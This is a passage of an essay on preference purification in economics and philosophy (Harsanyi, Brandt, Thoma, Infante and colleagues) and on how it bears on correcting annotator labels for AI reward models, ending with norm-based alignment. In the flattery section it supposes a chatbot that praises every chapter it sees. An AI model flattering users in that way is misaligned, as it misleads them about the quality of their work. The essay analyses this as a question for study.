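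An annotator who chooses the warm response because she mistakenly thinks its dose is safe is in Ron's position. But Harsanyi also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's urge to wash his hands dozens of times a day, or a taste people talk themselves into because it seems sophisticated. Since no missing fact explains these preferences, someone has to judge that they don't belong to the person at a deeper level, a bolder claim than saying he is wrong about a drug.

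As Velleman explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the philosopher Brandt proposed that a thing is good if a person would still desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, she not only uses logic and the best available evidence but also repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could change her desires. Brandt called this reflection value-free. It is attractive because which desires survive depends only on facts and logic, not on anyone else's values. It also covers people who know a fact but ignore it, such as an annotator who knows that an overdose can damage the liver but has never thought about it.

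*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, objects that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational ones. Picturing something again and again is a kind of conditioning. An annotator who imagines the cheerful greeting a hundred times may get sick of it, but this would show only that repetition can wear out a liking, not that the liking was false to begin with.

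### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists encountered this problem in experiments where people's choices depended on things that seemed irrelevant. In one, students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and typically valued the mug at $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and then said what they would sell it for, and their typical price was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational, but it is hard to say which price was wrong.

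A common response, called preference purification, is to treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend policies that steer people towards better choices "as judged by themselves", by which they mean the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

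Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences that don't depend on context, and purification tries to recover them. But rational choices need a psychological explanation just as much as irrational ones do, and nobody has described the mental process that would produce such preferences. Psychology gives no reason to expect one.

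They test the idea on Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, reasoning or willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. If these facts don't settle which matters more, he can take whatever is at the front of the counter without violating any principle of reasoning. His choices can therefore vary with the display, as Joe's do, so the variation doesn't prove that Joe has made a mistake.

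By the same argument, an annotator who picks whichever museum greeting is shown first may not have a hidden favourite. The developer has good reason to vary the order, but that doesn't justify treating one of her answers as her true preference.

Infante and colleagues allow that some choices are plainly mistaken. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, customers facing complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. The tariffs can be ranked objectively because it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. The dosage case is similar, since the answers can be checked against the packet, but the tone case is like the choice between cake and fruit, which has no objective ranking.

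### When someone purifies his own preferences

People sometimes revise an inconsistent choice and call the revision a correction. The statistician Leonard Savage did so after choosing between two pairs of options. Like many people, he initially preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000.

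Expected utility theory, of which Savage was a leading defender, rules out this pair of choices. Write *u* for the value a person places on each prize, and count nothing as zero. Preferring the certain $500,000 in the first choice implies that

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000)

and preferring the larger prize in the second implies the reverse. Savage redescribed both choices as a draw from the same 100 lottery tickets, and saw that only 11 of the tickets made any difference. He asked himself whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second choice and said that he had corrected an error.

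Infante and colleagues reply that Savage only added a third inclination to the two that conflicted, and then trusted the new one. They see nothing wrong with that, but they also see no proof that his reasoning led to the uniquely correct answer. The revised choice is his own only because he accepted the theory and did the revising himself.

A doctor who has to choose for an unconscious patient can't consult him. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a statistical substitute, in which the doctor fits a psychological model to the patient's answers in an earlier survey, removes the parts of the model that count as biases, and acts on what is left. Infante and colleagues object that this doesn't correct any false belief, because the survey told the patient the probabilities. They suggest calling the method regularisation, which means tidying data so that a model can use it. For example,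 an economist whose model gives every job seeker one home has to adjust the data for people with two homes or none, but wouldn't claim that the adjusted data show where those people really live.

Much of the processing of preference labels fits this description. A reward model needs scores that never form a cycle, and a developer may have to simplify divided or unstable labels to get them. This is defensible as regularisation, but it is misleading to present the result as what annotators truly prefer. Wang and colleagues came close to doing so when they described their filtered labels as estimates of a "ground-truth preference".

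### Does purification need an inner agent?

Daniel Hausman, who regards preferences as overall evaluations, had endorsed purification as a way of measuring welfare. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, sorts the critique into three objections: purified preferences have no psychological basis, there is little evidence about what they are, and policy should help people choose instead of satisfying preferences they don't act on. He denies that his account needs an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts about the actual Joe are enough to show that Joe would prefer the fruit if he made no mistake.

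*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a rejoinder, describes Joe more fully. He also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too strict with themselves. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the counter without enough money for it, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. He weighs the same considerations in both places but reaches different conclusions because he is attending to different things. Asking Joe which preference is really his doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on where he is.

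Hausman also suggested finding people's preferences through experiments that present the options without bias. But according to the rejoinder, people's choices and valuations can rank the same options differently, as their comparisons and scores sometimes do, and neither way of asking is obviously biased.

The rejoinder succeeds for Joe because he learns nothing from the mirror that he didn't already know in the cafeteria. If he had bought the cake because it was mislabeled as sugar-free, the two situations would not be on a par, since his later regret would rest on a fact he didn't know when he chose. Regret is therefore weak evidence of a mistake on its own, but much better evidence when it comes from learning something relevant.

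A later defence of purification relies on coherence instead of an inner agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if her attitudes became coherent with as little change as possible. This definition makes no claim about how her mind works. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to choose the cake anyway, his attitudes conflict, and replacing his intention to choose the cake would make them coherent.

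Dropping the intention to stay healthy would do the same, also with a single change. Defenders can choose between the two changes by appealing to the common view that health is usually good for people. They can use this evidence because they treat purified preferences only as evidence about welfare. But it comes from outside Joe's attitudes. An annotator can use coherence, like Rawls's method, to see that a principle and a label conflict, but often not to decide which of them should change.

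### Correcting means and leaving ends alone

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks what options remain for economists who want to defer to people's own view of their interests. She begins with a dilemma. If purified preferences are already in people's minds, every inconsistent choice must go against the person's better judgement, which is implausible. If they are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. Someone who had all the world's public information might not want to read or learn, but that doesn't show whether reading is good for her today, when she lacks that information.

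The same problem arises with labels. An annotator who already knew the safe dose would need neither response, and might prefer the warm one because it is pleasant to read. Her fully informed preference would be a bad guide to which response helps someone who doesn't know the dose.

Thoma's way out is to start from what people want for its own sake, such as health, pleasure or saving money, and treat preferences between options as conclusions about how to get it. These conclusions can be mistaken by the person's own lights. She adapts a framework by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which works in two stages:

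1. Set aside a choice only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information available to her, and would otherwise have chosen differently.
2. Among the remaining choices, count one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with the context, leave the comparison undecided.

The second stage drops the assumption that everyone has a complete set of context-free preferences. When a person's choices vary, Thoma takes this as a sign that what they want is too vague to rank the options, so there is no hidden ranking for an economist to find.

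The annotator who wanted a safe answer but believed that the higher dose was safe meets both conditions for setting a choice aside, so correcting her label doesn't change her aims. A colleague made the same mistake but would have picked the warm response anyway because she puts comfort first, so she meets only the first condition. Correcting her belief is still worthwhile, but a developer who then changes her label overrules her.

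The annotator who likes the cheerful greeting meets neither condition. Infante and colleagues compare correcting mistakes with limiting how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may be right to set a limit, but the child's wish for chocolate is a real desire for something pleasant, not a mistake. A developer who changes the label to favor a neutral greeting is in the parent's position, and can't defend the change by saying the annotator wanted it.

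Thoma admits that her approach still permits paternalism about means. This invites the objection that if economists defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, they should also defer to people who are wrong about how to get what they want. The objection has some force when people choose for themselves, but less against correcting labels, because the annotator usually isn't the one who will take the painkiller, and deferring to her false belief would put someone else at risk. For the same reason, overruling the annotator's taste in greetings takes little away from her. If it is paternalistic, it is mainly paternalistic towards users who enjoy cheerful greetings and will no longer get them.

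### A preference she would disown

Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose an annotator asks a chatbot what it thinks of the first chapter of her novel. One response calls the chapter brilliant and tells her to send it to publishers. The other praises the dialogue but recommends cutting the first three pages. She chooses the first. A week later, she rereads both and says she wishes she had chosen the second.

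Harsanyi would probably side with her later verdict. He argues that people want real success and respect, not only pleasant experiences, even if they couldn't tell an illusion of these from the real thing. His treatment of addiction is also close to this case. An addict may decide after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and still take it. If he shows he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help, Harsanyi counts the wish to stop as his real preference.

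But he doesn't assume that everyone would decide this way. A dying patient may reasonably prefer to stay on addictive painkillers, though Freud refused them in his last illness because he would rather think clearly in torment. A writer finishing a memoir for her grandchildren may likewise want encouragement more than criticism, and may still want it however long she reflects.

The critics of purification would compare the novelist with Joe. During the session she is thinking about her hopes for the book, and a week later she is thinking about its faults. If the chatbot had been blunt with her on a bad day, she might have regretted asking. Her second thoughts should override her first only if they rest on more than a change of mood. Whether they do depends on what she believed when she chose.

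| What she believed | What happened later | How to treat the label |
|---|---|---|
| The praise was an honest assessment | She learns that the chatbot praises every chapter it sees | Correct it, because she misunderstood what she was choosing |
| The praise was flattery, and she wanted it | She stands by her choice whenever she is asked | Keep it as a report of her taste |
| The praise was flattery, and she wanted it | She regrets it on some days and not on others | Treat neither verdict as her true preference |

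The first row shows a mistake about means, like Ron's. The annotator wanted to know how good the chapter was, and the flattering response misled her. The developer could test for this by asking annotators whether they thought the praise was accurate, then showing them the same praise for a plainly bad chapter. If many of them change their labels, the original labels overstated how much people want flattery.

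Thoma's approach leaves the question open in the third row, so the developer still doesn't know what to train. She could let users choose. A user who turns on a setting for blunt criticism has taken a step like the addict's visit to the doctor, and the chatbot can act on that step without a theory about the user's inner self. But many users will never touch the setting, so the developer still has to pick a default, and the labels in the third row don't determine what it should be.

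### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should stop looking for the right version of people's preferences. They hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference isn't a basic fact about a person. It can change over time and between contexts, which makes it a poor target for an assistant with many uses. It may also combine values that the person can't compare on a common scale, and a single reward score hides that difficulty.

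Their alternative is to align an AI system with normative standards that suit its social role. A system with a narrow job should meet the criteria for that job, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. The result would be many systems, each with norms appropriate to its use, instead of one system that satisfies the combined preferences of humanity.

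On this view, the default doesn't have to depend on the novelist's true preference. A manuscript adviser should give an honest assessment because that is an adviser's job, even if a particular writer would enjoy praise more. An app for writing birthday messages can flatter freely. The dosage case also becomes simpler. A system that gives medical information should state the safe dose, and the developer can say so without claiming that three annotators really preferred that answer.

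Annotators would still be needed, but they would be asked whether a response meets a particular norm, such as honesty, rather than which response they prefer overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods for confusing these two kinds of judgement. If they were separated, an annotator could withdraw her claim that the flattering review is honest and still enjoy flattery.

The main objection is that reaching agreement on norms also requires combining people's preferences. Writers, publishers, readers and the company may want different things from a manuscript adviser. If they vote on three or more possible standards, Arrow's theorem applies to their rankings just as it does to rankings of responses. If everyone has to agree, each of them has a veto, and a deadlock favours whoever benefits from the existing arrangement, which will often be the company. Somebody also has to decide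 who counts as having a stake.

The question of whether to purify preferences can arise here too. Writers might agree to a flattering adviser because they don't realise how indiscriminate its praise is. A developer would then have to choose between the agreement the writers made and the one they would have made with better information, which is the distinction Harsanyi draws.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a partial answer. They favour contractualist methods, which look for standards that people with different interests can each accept, rather than adding up how much each person wants something. Having many systems also reduces the need for agreement, since a blunt adviser and an encouraging one can both exist if users know which is which. And people who want different responses may still accept the same standard, as a novelist can want praise for her own chapter and agree that advisers shouldn't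 mislead writers. But the paper covers many topics briefly and offers a research agenda, not a worked-out procedure. If the parties still disagree after hearing one another's reasons, someone will have to combine their judgements by a rule, and those who lose may reasonably deny that they agreed to the resulting norm.
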